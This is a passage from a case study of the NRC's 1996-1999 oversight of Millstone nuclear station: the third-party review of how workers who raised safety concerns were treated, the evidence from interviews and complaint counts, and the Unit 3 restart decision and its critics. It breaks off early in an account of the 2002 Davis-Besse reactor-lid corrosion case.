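The NRC ordered a check of how the company treated its workers at Millstone because the company had identified its own failure several times without correcting it. Little Harbor Consultants, the firm that did the check, had to judge whether people would report a safety problem and what would happen to them if they did. It had no standard as definite as the drawings and calculations that engineers could use to check the plant's pumps and cables.

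### Five years of the same findings

In August 1991 a Northeast Utilities task group blamed employees' complaints on a lack of respect and trust between workers and managers, and on managers' inattention to routine concerns. In May 1995 an outside firm told the company that its culture of the 1980s had partly survived. In January 1996 another company team concluded that the employee concerns program did not work and that executives had never properly supported it. The team also found that managers could rarely admit a mistake, and that the company had not carried out earlier recommendations in any coordinated way. According to the NRC's summary, these reviews repeatedly found that managers tended to punish rather than reward people who raised safety concerns. In July 1996 another team blamed top management, whose style it called "arrogant".

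The NRC had also failed to change the company's behaviour, even though it had investigated many employees' complaints, confirmed a good number of them and penalized the company. In December 1995 it formed the Millstone Independent Review Group to study how both the company and the agency had handled such cases over the previous ten years.

In September 1996, the group reported that it had found an unhealthy workplace that did not tolerate dissent, and repeated discrimination against people who spoke up. Employees believed that the managers responsible had escaped proper discipline. The group saw the high number of complaints workers had taken to the NRC, an average of 42 a year, as a sign that the company's own channels had failed. Callan later acknowledged that none of the group's findings were new.

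The NRC took the hundreds of design faults then coming to light as further evidence that employees were afraid, since they had apparently been reluctant to report them. This inference is weaker than the others because many of Millstone's errors were in old calculations, where workers may not have noticed them.

The NRC needed an outsider to check whether the company carried out its plans and whether workers noticed any difference. After so many reviews, another diagnosis or promise from the company would have been worth little.

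### The order of 24 October 1996

The order had four main clauses. The first required the company, within 60 days, to submit and start carrying out a comprehensive plan for handling safety issues and protecting the people who raised them. The plan had to address the causes that the company's July team and the NRC's review group had identified.

The second clause gave the company 30 days to propose an outside overseer for the NRC's approval. Once approved, the overseer had 30 days to write an oversight plan, which the NRC also had to approve. The overseer would observe the company's work and audit how the company handled employees' concerns. Where necessary, it would also investigate alleged harassment. Its staff could go anywhere on the site once they had security clearance. The overseer had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least once a quarter, and the company had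 to respond to each recommendation.

Under the third clause, when a worker brought the overseer a safety concern, the overseer was to encourage the worker to take it to the company or, if the worker would not, to the NRC. If the worker refused both, the overseer had to accept the concern and forward it to the NRC. The overseer had to protect the worker's identity but could not withhold it from the NRC. The clause stopped the overseer from becoming a permanent substitute for the company's own program, but it also left workers who distrusted both the company and the NRC with no fully confidential way to raise a concern.

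The fourth clause set no end date for oversight, which would continue until the company had shown "by its performance", to the NRC's satisfaction, that it had corrected the conditions behind the order. With a fixed date, the company could have just waited for oversight to end. But the clause did not say what performance would be enough, and the covering letter said only that the NRC would look at the question 12 to 24 months after the plan took effect.

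The company proposed Little Harbor in December 1996. NRC staff interviewed each team member by telephone, required sworn statements of financial independence and gave conditional approval in April 1997. John Beck, who led the team, had chaired the group that set policy for the Comanche Peak Response Team. Another member had coordinated the employee concerns program at the South Texas nuclear plant. A third, Billie Garde, had spent years criticizing the NRC's handling of harassment complaints, which made it hard to dismiss the team as friends of the industry or the agency. Little Harbor began work before the NRC approved its plan in July, accepting that it might have to redo some of it.

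### What the company built

A task force of volunteers, including contractors and union members, drew up the company's plan of more than 130 actions. The company began carrying it out in February 1997.

The largest change was to the employee concerns program, which grew from three or four full-time people to about 25, about 15 of them contractors. A trained interviewer first wrote down the concern, checked the wording with the worker, and tried to settle it informally or through a supervisor. If that failed, the staff classified the concern and proposed how to resolve it. An investigator then determined whether it was justified and kept the worker informed. The program kept names confidential even when workers did not ask it to.

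The company also set up an Employee Concerns Oversight Panel of about 16 volunteers from across the workforce, who reported to the president of the nuclear business. The panel audited the concerns program and surveyed about 300 people each quarter. It could also run a quick survey after an upsetting event to find out whether people had become afraid to speak. The company required the panel's agreement before restart. But most members served part-time at first, and the panel was not fully operating until October 1997.

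Workers also rated their own supervisors on a scale from 1 (ineffective) to 8 (extraordinary). The average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997 and 5.80 in November 1997, when the company received 2,597 responses. Managers who scored below 4 had to follow an improvement plan. Most of the gain came by June, before much of the program was working. Workers may have been responding to the new senior managers who arrived in late 1996, or to the attention itself.

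Efforts to improve the wider work environment, as distinct from handling individual complaints, lagged badly. No properly staffed group was responsible for them until December 1997. The company might therefore have investigated a worker's complaint about a supervisor quite well but done little about the supervisor.

### How Little Harbor measured change

In May 1997 Little Harbor told the company that its plan was a reasonable start but did not cover the whole order. The plan also failed to say clearly how anyone would know whether it had succeeded. The company eventually set four criteria for restart, and Little Harbor's work produced evidence on each:

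| The company had to show that | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Employees are willing to raise concerns | Interviews with workers; surveys; numbers of concerns |
| Managers evaluate, rank and resolve the issues employees raise | Little Harbor's review of the corrective action program |
| The employee concerns program resolves what other channels do not | Case files; interviews with people who had used the program |
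| Line managers find and fix groups where people are afraid or unable to speak | The company's list of problem groups; Little Harbor's own investigations |

Little Harbor used its own list of 12 attributes that organizations with a strong safety culture usually have. It grouped them under the company's four criteria and graded both the attributes and the criteria on a five-step colour scale: red (significant weakness), yellow minus, yellow, yellow plus and green (world class). The company knew that anything graded below yellow was not good enough for restart, but it did not have to reach green.

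Little Harbor measured change mainly by interviewing workers. It interviewed 239 in June and July 1997 to provide a baseline, then 298 in February 1998, choosing them to represent every work group and department. It asked whether they would raise concerns, whether they trusted the company to handle them properly, and whether people on the site questioned what they were told.

Interviews on this scale should reveal widespread fear, but they can miss a single bad supervisor. Suppose three of a supervisor's ten employees are afraid to speak, and the interviewers pick two of the ten at random. The chance that they pick none of the three is 7/10 × 6/9, or about 47%. Frightened employees may also hide their fear from an interviewer, especially one their employer is paying.

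Little Harbor's other methods partly made up for this. Its team read case files, sat in on meetings, interviewed people who had raised concerns and met with anyone who wanted to talk. Beck told the Commission that many people came to talk at first, and that the company never refused the team access to a meeting, a document or a person.

The case files showed problems that a general survey would probably have missed. In June 1997 Little Harbor found that the concerns program's manual did not cover contractors working elsewhere or the training of investigators. In July it reported that staff were not following the manual and closed some cases without properly resolving them, and that some employees had lost confidence in the program. By December it judged the program to be working effectively. In its last assessment before restart, it reported that 88% of the people it had contacted would use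 the program again.

It also tested the ordinary system for reporting faults. Of 100 reports it examined, the company had given only three a questionable priority, and it still handled two of those as seriously as they deserved. The investigations that followed were weaker. They often stopped before finding a specific cause, and the company was reluctant to deal with poor performance by individuals. This matters because people stop reporting faults if nothing happens when they do.

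*Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station* (Callan, 1997) reports that on 13 November 1997 Little Harbor told the company its training for managers covered too little about retaliation, chilling effects and the activities the law protects. Little Harbor also said the company knew which managers and supervisors were causing trouble but was slow to act. Less than five months later, on 7 April 1998, Little Harbor graded all four criteria acceptable for restart.

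Much had changed in between, including the staffing of the work-environment group and the training of supervisors. Still, the team had no formula for turning interview answers into colours, so the grades depended on its judgement. The pass also meant judging that the remaining work could wait. Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations by then. It had fully accepted the company's response to 43 and accepted another 24 subject to further monitoring. It still had to evaluate 40 responses, and the company had not yet answered the other four recommendations.

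NRC staff also reviewed Little Harbor's work and found faults in it. A team that visited in December 1997 and January 1998 noted that Little Harbor had not formally tracked the company's responses to its recommendations. Its first quarterly report mostly referred readers to meeting slides. Little Harbor had also not yet evaluated the employee oversight panel or several parts of the work-environment program. It then did the missing reviews and wrote a fuller report.

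The NRC team read 18 of the concerns program's case files, found the investigations unbiased and their conclusions well supported, and confirmed in two cases that the company had completed the promised correction. But the agency did not repeat the interviews, so it had no large sample of its own to compare with those of Little Harbor and the company on the central question of whether workers felt free to speak. In the transcript of the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999), the chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked whether the staff had done any independent verification. Helen Pastis, who coordinated the work, answered that they had talked to some employees, but not to enough for a statistical conclusion. William Travers added that an NRC contractor had visited about every three weeks and followed up Little Harbor's work.

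### Two disciplinary cases and the board that followed

In July 1997 the company disciplined present and former members of its training department, and was then accused of discriminating against them and frightening their colleagues. That summer it also acted against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. It later decided that the action against the contractors was inappropriate, reversed it and took steps to repair the harm.

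Little Harbor investigated both cases itself and issued formal reports. It was a weakness in the company's procedures, though not necessarily the only one, that senior managers had not properly reviewed such decisions before they took effect. A company can reinstate someone afterwards, but by then other employees may already be reluctant to raise concerns.

The company responded by creating an Executive Review Board, whose charter it completed in December 1997. The board reviewed proposed written reprimands, suspensions, demotions, removals and dismissals, for contractors as well as employees. It also reviewed layoffs of contractors, except those due to the end of a planned job. Its four members were the vice president of operations and the managers responsible for personnel, contracts and the work environment. The chairman of the employee panel and a company lawyer also attended.

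The board mainly asked whether the action might break the NRC's employee-protection rule (10 CFR 50.7) or, even if lawful, have a chilling effect. The second test is stricter than the law, because a company can have a legitimate reason to discipline someone and still make other employees afraid to raise concerns.

The board dealt with more than 734 cases in 1998. John Carlin, the vice president who chaired it by then, gave the Commission an example from that week. A manager choosing which contractors to lay off had ignored the agreed procedure and could not give a consistent reason for the choices. The board sent the decision back. The case shows that the board did not automatically approve what it was given, although one reversal is little evidence of how it handled the other 700-odd cases.

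A third incident occurred while the NRC's team was at Millstone that winter. The company moved a maintenance manager to another department, and people who worked for the manager questioned whether the move was proper. NRC staff thought the company recognized the danger sooner this time.

Callan took all three incidents as signs that management would now admit mistakes and correct them quickly. This is partly fair, since earlier reviews had criticized Millstone's managers for never admitting they were wrong. But the two summer cases came months after the plan had started, when the company had every reason to be careful and Little Harbor was on the site. The managers' quick reversals under outside scrutiny are weak evidence of what they would do without it.

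In January 1999 the NRC was also still considering enforcement over possible retaliation in the valve case. The staff expected to announce the result only after the Commission had decided whether to end the oversight. The Commission would therefore decide whether the company's treatment of employees had improved enough without a ruling on the best-known recent test of it.

### What the numbers of complaints could show

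The NRC calls a complaint that reaches it an *allegation*. Workers could also take a concern to the company's program, and some may have done both. By April 1998 the figures stood as follows:

| | 1996 | 1997 | January and February 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 |
| Of these, confirmed | 14 | 10 | |
| Of these, still open | 21 | 24 | |
| Concerns taken to the company | 96 | 199 | 47 |
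| Of these, confirmed | 53 | 109 | |
| Company's share of all complaints | 57% | 73% | 82% |

Millstone produced more allegations in 1997 than any other American nuclear site. The review group had treated an average of 42 a year as a symptom of failure, but the staff declined to treat 74 as one. Callan gave three reasons. He said managers were vigorously urging people to speak up. Other troubled plants had also kept producing many allegations after improving their programs, at least during busy periods of construction or maintenance. Finally, employees seemed willing to take their concerns to the company, which was receiving far more complaints than the NRC.

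The first two reasons explain why the number of allegations might stay high at a recovering plant, but they do not show that Millstone was recovering. The number reaching the NRC depends on how many problems workers notice, what share they report, and what share of those reports goes to the NRC. Suppose workers notice 500 problems, report 20%, and take 40% of those reports to the NRC. The NRC then receives 40 allegations and the company receives 60 concerns.

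If people become less afraid and report 40% of the 500 problems, but take only 20% of those reports to the NRC, the agency still receives 40 while the company's total rises to 160. That resembles what happened at Millstone. But the same figures would appear if people were as afraid as before and noticed twice as many problems. In 1997 many contractors were helping the company search the plant for faults, so workers probably did notice more.

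The third reason is stronger, because the company's share of complaints rose sharply. If workers had trusted the company as little as before, most of the extra complaints might have gone to the NRC. But a doubling of the program's caseload could also mean that workers trusted the program but still distrusted their bosses. Garde told the Commission she hoped the company could dismantle much of this system within a few years, as managers learned to settle problems themselves. By that standard, if the program succeeded, its caseload would eventually fall to a low level.

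The number of concerns the company received doubled, but it confirmed about 55% of them in both years. If the campaign had mainly attracted trivial complaints, that share would probably have fallen, so the extra concerns seem to have been about as well founded as the earlier ones. However, the company itself judged the concerns, and they covered matters such as sexual harassment and industrial safety as well as nuclear safety.

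The share of closed cases that the NRC confirmed fell from 28% to 20%, or from 14 to 10 of the 50 cases closed in each year. The drop may not reflect an improvement, because chance alone could easily produce one of that size and 45 cases were still open.

By January 1999 the NRC had been receiving less than one allegation a month for six or seven months. The staff now counted the low number as evidence of success and said that a rise would alert them to trouble. Garde also expected any backsliding to show up in allegations and public complaints. Angry and confident employees are likely to complain, but frightened employees may not complain at all.

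The rise in requests for confidentiality was similarly ambiguous. Jackson asked why more people were requesting it if they felt free to speak. Carlin blamed the company's reorganization, which had left some people embarrassed at losing their posts. David Amerine, another vice president, took the rise as a good sign that people who would once have complained anonymously now trusted the program with their names. Both explanations are plausible. But if the company can interpret more confidential complaints as progress, it should say in advance what sort of change it would consider a sign of trouble.

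The company kept a list of "focus areas", groups where people had trouble raising or resolving issues. The list shrank from 33 groups in mid-1997 to nine in March 1998, but NRC staff noticed that the company had added no new groups, even though its specialists were still intervening in disputes. The company explained that it no longer listed a group if it caught the problem early. The staff accepted the policy but warned that the length of the list might no longer be a useful measure.

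Callan had said that the high number of allegations was not "by itself" a sign of failure. That was right, but it meant the case for improvement depended on other evidence, above all Little Harbor's interviews. The company's own surveys also supported that case. In the last quarter of 1998, 89% of the people the employee panel surveyed said they would take a concern to their managers. The other 11% are a reason to be cautious, because a worker who stays silent may be the only one who has seen a particular fault.

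### Ending the oversight

In May 1998 the Commission accepted that the company had made enough progress with its workforce to support restarting Unit 3, on condition that Little Harbor stayed. The staff wanted at least six months of further evidence. When the Commission authorized the restart in June, it added that the outside oversight should end as soon as feasible.

Little Harbor gradually withdrew from daily affairs. Beck had suggested that the order could end when his team's presence no longer made a difference, and by January 1999 he thought it no longer did. This test is sensible but hard to apply while the overseer is still there. The seven months in which Little Harbor did less came closest to testing how Millstone would do without it.

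NRC staff visited in August 1998 and found that the company had kept up its improvements. They also listed eight matters to watch, including a personnel dispute inside the concerns program, a new vice president for personnel, and a reorganization that would cut the number of managers from about 126 to 58. The staff returned in October and reported adequate progress on all eight. However, on one of them, a plan for the personnel department to take over some of the program's investigations, the company had done too little for the staff to reach a firm conclusion.

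Travers (1999) recommended in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* that the Commission end the oversight. He cited steady performance, favourable surveys and the fall in allegations, but acknowledged "still some fragility" in the programs. The staff wanted further inspections, and the company promised outside audits.

At the 19 January meeting, Jackson was dissatisfied with the staff's plans for replacing Little Harbor. She told them they had to inspect this area as rigorously as any technical one, and asked for a written list of what they would look for and what would trigger further action. Several local groups wanted Little Harbor to remain at least on call until the reorganization ended.

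The NRC had also lost credibility. On 31 December its inspector general had reported on how the staff handled harassment complaints at Millstone, and in February the NRC set up an independent team to re-examine three of the investigations. John Markowicz, vice chairman of Connecticut's advisory council, argued that workers who did not trust the company's program might now also hesitate to go to the NRC.

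The company wanted to keep using Little Harbor for periodic assessments, but Little Harbor's contract barred it from any work for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the order ended, much like the ban on Parsons. The NRC staff agreed to let the company change the restriction. Travers said that Little Harbor had been suitably critical for 20 months and that local people trusted it.

Those were good practical reasons. A new firm would have had to learn the site and win workers' trust, and Little Harbor had already criticized the company in public many times. But a ban on future work protects independence only if the verifier expects the regulator to enforce it. Once the NRC had waived the ban for a firm that did well, the next verifier could reasonably hope for the same treatment and would know that the client's goodwill might lead to more work.

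Jackson asked how anyone could be sure that Little Harbor would stay objective once it worked for the company without an order. Beck answered that the public and the NRC would receive its reports at the same time as management, which he said gave "absolute assurance". Simultaneous release prevents a client from quietly rewriting a draft, as PG&E had been able to do at Diablo Canyon, but it doesn't prevent the verifier from leaving things out. Little Harbor also promised to run a toll-free line for anyone with a concern about Millstone for as long as the assessments continued.

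The Commission lifted the order in early 1999. An NRC official told Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council in February 2000 that the Commission had lifted it on the condition that Little Harbor continue to oversee the company. Little Harbor's contract had barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for a year after the order ended, but the Commission now expected it to do that work.

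## The Millstone restart decision, its critics and the plant's later record

By the spring of 1998 the Commission had findings from Sargent & Lundy on Unit 3's engineering, from Little Harbor on the treatment of employees, and from its own inspectors. The NRC staff had drawn up a restart assessment plan, which listed the issues the company had to resolve before the unit could run. The Commission had no formula for combining the findings, and a good result on one issue could not make up for a failure on another. Sound engineering, for example, would not have been enough if workers had still been afraid to speak.

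This test was formally strict, but a lot depended on what the staff would call "acceptable", because they could pass an issue for restart and leave its unfinished part for later inspection.

### From separate checks to one vote

The Commission divided the issues between two public meetings. On 1 May 1998 it considered the work environment, the company's internal quality assurance, and the backlog of work that the company wanted to put off until after restart. Bruce Kenyon, who had run the company's nuclear business since September 1996, told the meeting that all but one of the officers and about 85% of the directors were new in their posts (NRC transcript, *Briefing on Selected Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3*, 1998).

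The Commission accepted all three areas on 19 May, with conditions that the NRC (1998) announced two days later. Little Harbor had to stay, and NRC staff had to review the backlog every quarter and send a special team to inspect it before the end of the next refuelling outage. The same team would check whether quality assurance was still working.

An eight-hour meeting on 2 June covered the engineering check and the remaining issues. By then the staff also had the results of a two-week inspection in April, carried out while the company was preparing the plant for restart. Fourteen inspectors from NRC headquarters and all four regions had spent more than 2,000 hours on it. They could watch people operate the plant, which Sargent & Lundy could not test in the same way by reviewing documents and equipment.

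The inspectors concluded that the plant and its staff were ready, subject to some corrections. Operators had performed poorly when they first heated the plant, and two valves were in the wrong position. Kenyon told the Commission that the operators had thought they knew the work but were rusty after two years. The company put extra operators and managers in the control room.

Work planning was weaker. The NRC (1998) reported that the company started only 60% of scheduled jobs on average and finished 54% on time. In May, workers treated a leaking valve in the reactor's cooling system as a routine repair, despite several signs that its stem had separated from its disc. The NRC staff still passed work planning because they had found no case in which poor scheduling harmed a safety system.

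The checks partly relied on one another. The staff judged the corrective action program using Little Harbor's assessment as well as their own inspections, and the April team read earlier reports by the company and the NRC. Callan noted that the staff's findings agreed with Little Harbor's. That agreement is reassuring, but less so than if each group had worked without seeing the others' conclusions.

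Callan also asked Bill Jones, an NRC risk analyst from another region who had never worked on Millstone, to review about 170 of Sargent & Lundy's discrepancy reports. Jones found none graded at the wrong level, but he noticed that the company had filed only one formal event report for all the confirmed Level 3 findings, and questioned whether it was reporting design problems properly. The NRC's reactor office took up that question separately.

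All four commissioners approved the staff's recommendation in votes dated from 3 to 11 June, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998). The decision of 15 June allowed the engineering check at Unit 3 to end, moved the unit from Category 3 to Category 2 on the watch list, and left Callan to decide when the remaining work was complete (Hoyle, *Staff Requirements*, 1998).

Callan gave approval on 29 June, the day the company declared the unit ready, and the unit restarted in July. The company had agreed to pause at about 30, 50, 75 and 90% of full power and discuss its results with the NRC. The NRC (1998) said it would do its own assessment before the plant went further. The pauses made the decision easier to reverse, since NRC staff could hold the reactor at low power if the operators struggled.

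### A verifier paid by the company it checks

Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council had watched the engineering check closely, attending more than 100 meetings and listening to calls between Sargent & Lundy and the company. Yet the council dropped the word "independent" from the program's name. According to the transcript of the June meeting, the NRC's *Briefing on Remaining Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3* (1998), council co-chair Terry Concannon said it did so because the public doubted that a contractor could be objective when the utility was paying it.

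Jackson asked whether the council would now put the word "independent" back. John Markowicz, the vice chairman, suggested "almost independent". He said true independence would have required the contractor to be functionally and financially separate from the utility, but he thought the arrangement was good enough.

Markowicz had been reassured to see the company's staff look startled in meetings by some of the contractor's questions, which suggested that nobody had warned them privately. Concannon had heard the company press its views too hard on the telephone and was glad that Sargent & Lundy held firm. He counted about 18 disagreements between the two companies that the NRC had to help settle. These disputes are better evidence of independence than a sworn statement about shareholdings, because a firm eager to please its client would probably have given way before the NRC became involved.

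Concannon also took comfort from the contractor's need to protect its reputation while the whole nuclear industry was watching. This is a weaker safeguard, because many of the companies watching were possible clients. They might avoid a firm that had missed a serious fault, but they might also avoid one known for keeping reactors shut over doubtful points. Concern for its reputation therefore gives a firm good reason to be competent, but less reason to be strict in close cases.

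The NRC relied on supervision to address this concern. Eugene Imbro, who oversaw the check for the agency, said that its communication rules had never changed. Supervision dealt well with private influence during the check, but it could not change where the firm got its income afterwards. The NRC could have weakened the financial tie by choosing the firm itself and billing the company, but most engineers qualified to check a reactor's design would still have depended on the industry for work.

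Donald Del Core, a retired Northeast Utilities employee, complained that Billie Garde of Little Harbor had acted as a consultant, joined negotiations and given the company early notice of problems. He said the NRC's inspector general was investigating.

Two employees defended Garde. Harry Blank said Garde had been involved in settling Blank's dispute with the company, but only by offering advice. Mike Meehan, who investigated cases for the employee concerns program, said Little Harbor had never interfered in them. Both men had lost their jobs at Millstone and been rehired, so they had some reason to think well of the new managers, and Meehan worked for a program that Little Harbor was evaluating. Even by Blank's account, Garde advised on a dispute of the kind Little Harbor was there to assess. The advice may well have helped, but a verifier that helps settle a case has a stake in finding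 that the company settled it well.

### How many small errors are too many

David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accused the NRC of ignoring its own rule for widening the engineering check. Under that rule, multiple Level 4 findings could lead the staff to look for similar errors in other systems. Lochbaum counted 158 Level 4 findings caused by problems with calculations, more than the next three causes combined. Imbro had told the public that none of them was significant for safety. Lochbaum pointed out that Level 4 findings were by definition not significant for safety, so Imbro's reasoning would have ruled out a wider check however many of them the contractor found.

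William Travers, who led the NRC's Millstone office, gave a better answer at the meeting. The staff had looked for patterns in the Level 4 findings that might cast doubt on the design of systems nobody had examined, and had found none. This was at least a test the company could have failed, but Travers did not say how strong a pattern would have been enough to fail it. Lochbaum also had a telling example of a calculation that mattered. Sargent & Lundy had missed an error in the analysis of the spray system that contributed to the damage to its pipe joints earlier that year.

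Lochbaum also objected that the contractor had rejected too many of the company's first answers. He compared the process to a multiple-choice test in which the teacher lets a pupil keep guessing until the answer is right. Imbro replied with figures:

| Outcome of the company's first answer | Reports |
|---|---|
| Preliminary reports evaluated | 977 |
| First answer not accepted | 204 |
| Of these, the contractor needed more information | more than 140 |
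| Of these, the answer raised a new question | more than 20 |
| Of these, the contractor wanted a fuller correction | 37 |

If the company had been guessing, its answers would have been wrong in most of these cases, but it was mostly asked to explain them further. NRC inspectors examined all 37 remaining cases and concluded that they mainly involved confirming or documenting a correction. In one, both sides agreed that a steel plate was strong enough, and the contractor only wanted the engineers to write down why. The figures resolve most of Lochbaum's objection, but they do not show how well the company would have corrected its mistakes if nobody had been reading its answers.

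### The regulator's part in the failure

Other critics were more concerned about the NRC. Deborah Katz and Rosemary Bassilakis of the Citizens Awareness Network, a group from towns near New England's reactors, asked the Commission to revoke the company's licence. Katz said the agency had tolerated similar mismanagement at several plants in the region and that nobody had lost a job over it. Bassilakis said the NRC's Millstone office still had the same inspectors as during the plant's decline.

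Commissioner Edward McGaffigan called this a political statement and denied that the staff were all the same people. He said the Commission's job was to judge Kenyon's team on its results, and the two women had not challenged any of the staff's main findings. That was a fair answer to the demand for revocation but a weaker one about the NRC itself, because the Commission was relying on the staff's judgement that the plant was fit to run. Inspectors from other regions and Jones's review gave the Commission some protection against local loyalties, but the inspectors and Jones also worked for the NRC.

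Lochbaum made the same point more precisely, saying that the NRC had ordered an outside check when it doubted that the company could correct its own faults, but that nobody had done an equivalent check of the changes the NRC had made to itself. Jackson mentioned reports by the agency's inspector general and by the General Accounting Office, which investigated federal agencies for Congress. Lochbaum replied that these reports had identified problems but had not tested whether the NRC's response fixed them.

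One of those reports, from May 1997, had concluded that the NRC lacked objective criteria for deciding when a troubled plant had to shut. Lochbaum said that Manual Chapter 0350 set out steps for a restart but that he had found no comparable process for a shutdown. Jackson agreed that media attention had led to the action at Millstone. Commissioner Nils Diaz answered that no single measure could determine when to act, and that the NRC could regulate a company but could not control its future behaviour. McGaffigan listed other plants, including D.C. Cook in Michigan, that had shut after NRC inspections or faced tough action.

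Those cases show that the NRC was willing to act in the late 1990s, but they do not answer the objection about criteria. That objection matters for a restart because the Commission was counting on the staff to notice any relapse. Del Core reminded the Commission that Millstone Unit 2 had shut down in the mid-1990s, gone through the same restart procedure and received permission to run again in August 1995. The NRC put the unit on the watch list five months later, and it shut down again in February 1996. The 1998 review was far more thorough, but the NRC had also been satisfied with the earlier one.

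Critics had little time to study the evidence for the second decision. Bassilakis received the staff's main paper on the Saturday before the Tuesday meeting. Hoyle confirms that participants got it that Saturday and adds that the general public got it only at the meeting. Del Core complained that several of the latest inspection reports were not yet available. Public meetings are a weaker check when outsiders have not had time to read the reasons for the conclusions they question.

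### Whether the improvement would last

Katz asked why Millstone still could not stand on its own after two years, millions of dollars and two consulting firms. She said most workers who cannot do the job by the end of a probationary period lose it, but the NRC seemed ready to give the company another probationary period. She also cited a company planning document from January 1998 in which managers wrote of a need to "isolate cynics". Kenyon had told the Commission on 1 May that the company had promptly repudiated the phrase and ordered an independent investigation. The response reflected well on the top managers, but the phrase suggests that some people below them still saw critics as an obstacle.

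Mark Holloway of the Citizens Regulatory Commission, a local group, worried about deferred work and thought the pressure to cut costs would return because Connecticut was about to open its electricity market to competition. When Diaz asked for a specific safety problem that should prevent restart, Holloway pointed to the accumulation of small problems and to recurring faults.

Before the critics spoke that day, Kenyon had told Jackson that most of the new arrangements were permanent. The extra operators would leave the control room after the reactor reached full power, but the company would keep its review board for disciplinary cases, its employee panel and its regular surveys, and would track about 90 performance measures. As another safeguard, 1,657 Millstone workers signed a letter promising that they would never again tolerate a lowering of standards. Many of them had worked there during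 the decline, so the promise depended on managers continuing to listen.

The Commission partly accepted the critics' point, acknowledging that only long-term performance could show whether the corrective action program would last. It backed another team inspection within a year of restart. Little Harbor was due to leave as soon as feasible, so the NRC needed to be able to detect any decline early.

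Bassilakis also suspected that the NRC was working to the company's timetable. She said the company would lose $13 million a month from its customers unless Unit 3 was running at 95% power by 1 July. The NRC gave its approval two days before that date, but this is weak evidence that it hurried to help the company, which could hardly have met the deadline with four planned pauses on the way to full power.

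### Millstone after the restart

The Commission allowed Unit 2 to restart in the spring of 1999. According to the NRC, the Commission told the staff to monitor the corrective action program and the work environment closely enough to catch any decline early. Northeast Utilities had already decided to retire Unit 1, so the Commission made only two restart decisions at the site.

The company's largest penalties are weak evidence of whether those decisions were right. The $2.1 million fine of December 1997 covered violations at all three units, including 33 of the 37 serious potential violations that inspectors had identified at Unit 3 in 1996. In September 1999 Northeast Utilities companies pleaded guilty to federal felonies involving water pollution and false statements to the NRC about the training of reactor operators, and agreed to pay $10 million. Bassilakis had warned the Commission in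 June 1998 that such investigations were under way, and had asked whether anyone would let a person on trial for drunken driving drive a school bus. The pleas bore out the suspicion, but the false statements dated from before Kenyon's team took over.

The case of the two valve contractors is a better test because it arose under the new managers. Kenyon told the Commission on 1 May 1998 that the dismissals, which the company had reversed, were retaliatory, so the Commission knew when it approved the work environment that retaliation had occurred during the recovery. Since the company had not prevented retaliation, the decision makes sense only if the Commission was judging how the company dealt with it.

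Later evidence is harder to connect with the restart. Dominion, a Virginia energy company, bought Millstone in 2001, so the plant's record after that, good or bad, cannot show whether the previous owner had made lasting reforms. In 2015 Dominion reached a settlement with the NRC that again called for outside evaluation, but this came 17 years after the first restart, too late to be strong evidence about the work of Little Harbor or Sargent & Lundy.

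Running without a serious accident is also weak evidence of good management. Suppose a badly run reactor has a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average, and a well-run one once in 10,000. Two badly run reactors would still have about a 95% chance of getting through 25 years without one, compared with 99.5% for two well-run reactors. An accident would have counted heavily against the Commission's decision, but repeated faults, workers' complaints and the results of surprise inspections are much more informative than the absence of one.

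*Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, by Carroll and Hatakenaka, draws on several years of research at Millstone. It describes a deeply fractured culture that changed under a combination of powerful forces, including an unprecedented intervention by the regulator. New managers, heavy spending, the threat of permanent closure and outside verification all arrived at about the same time. Nobody can say how much of the change the verifiers caused, because there is no similar plant that had everything except the verifiers. The evidence is better on their narrower task, which was to tell the NRC whether a change had happened, because they reported specific faults and the company corrected them.

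Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal, in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2005), trace the original decline to Northeast Utilities' strategy of cutting costs to prepare for competition. Dave Collins, a Millstone employee, had described the same strategy to the Commission in June 1998. He said that managers in the earlier period received yearly bonuses of 7 to 14% of salary for reducing work and budgets, and that they put off jobs they could not eliminate. If that account is right, the outside firms were examining the results of the company's financial incentives. Neither the engineering order nor the order on employees' concerns required anyone to verify how the company would set budgets and bonuses once the reactors were earning money again.

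## The Davis-Besse restart panel and its checklist, 2002 to 2004

Three years after Millstone Unit 2 restarted, the NRC was again holding a reactor shut until its owner could show that it was fit to run the plant. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's plant near Toledo, Ohio, a panel of NRC staff listed what the company had to put right, and the agency's own inspectors did most of the checking. Unlike at Millstone, the NRC did not order the company to hire outside verifiers before restart.

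### A hole in the reactor's lid

The cooling water at Davis-Besse contains boric acid. The rods that control the reaction pass through nozzles in the steel lid, or *head*, of the reactor vessel. In early 2001 workers found cracks running around some of the nozzles at the Oconee plant. That August the NRC required every plant with a pressurized-water reactor, the type at Oconee and Davis-Besse, to report on the condition of its nozzles and its plans to inspect them.

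NRC staff first wanted prompt inspections at the vulnerable plants but then let owners wait, according to Electricity Forum's *Ohio Nuclear Plant Can Reopen, Agency Says*. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that it had delayed its inspection to avoid shutting down the reactor and losing electricity production.

Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002, and on 6 March employees found a cavity in the reactor lid near nozzle 3, where acid had eaten almost all the way through six inches of steel. According to the company's explanation, reported in the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), the nozzle had cracked from the combined effect of stress and reactor water, coolant had leaked through the crack, and boric acid in the coolant had corroded the lid. NRC staff called this account plausible but thought the order and speed of events too uncertain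 for a definite conclusion. They accepted it as good enough for the company to go ahead with a replacement lid.

The leak's duration was the stronger evidence against management. Company rules required workers to clean boric acid off the lid, inspect the steel for corrosion and trace the leak, but they had not removed all the acid, inspected the affected areas or found the source. Powdered acid had also spread around the reactor building, and the company had shown too little curiosity about it.

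In August 2002 the company blamed managers who had put production first and done the minimum that regulations required. It also found that its corrective action program had treated symptoms, ranked problems too low and failed to find their causes. In May 2003 the NRC graded this failure red, the highest risk grade on its scale of green, white, yellow and red for inspection findings.

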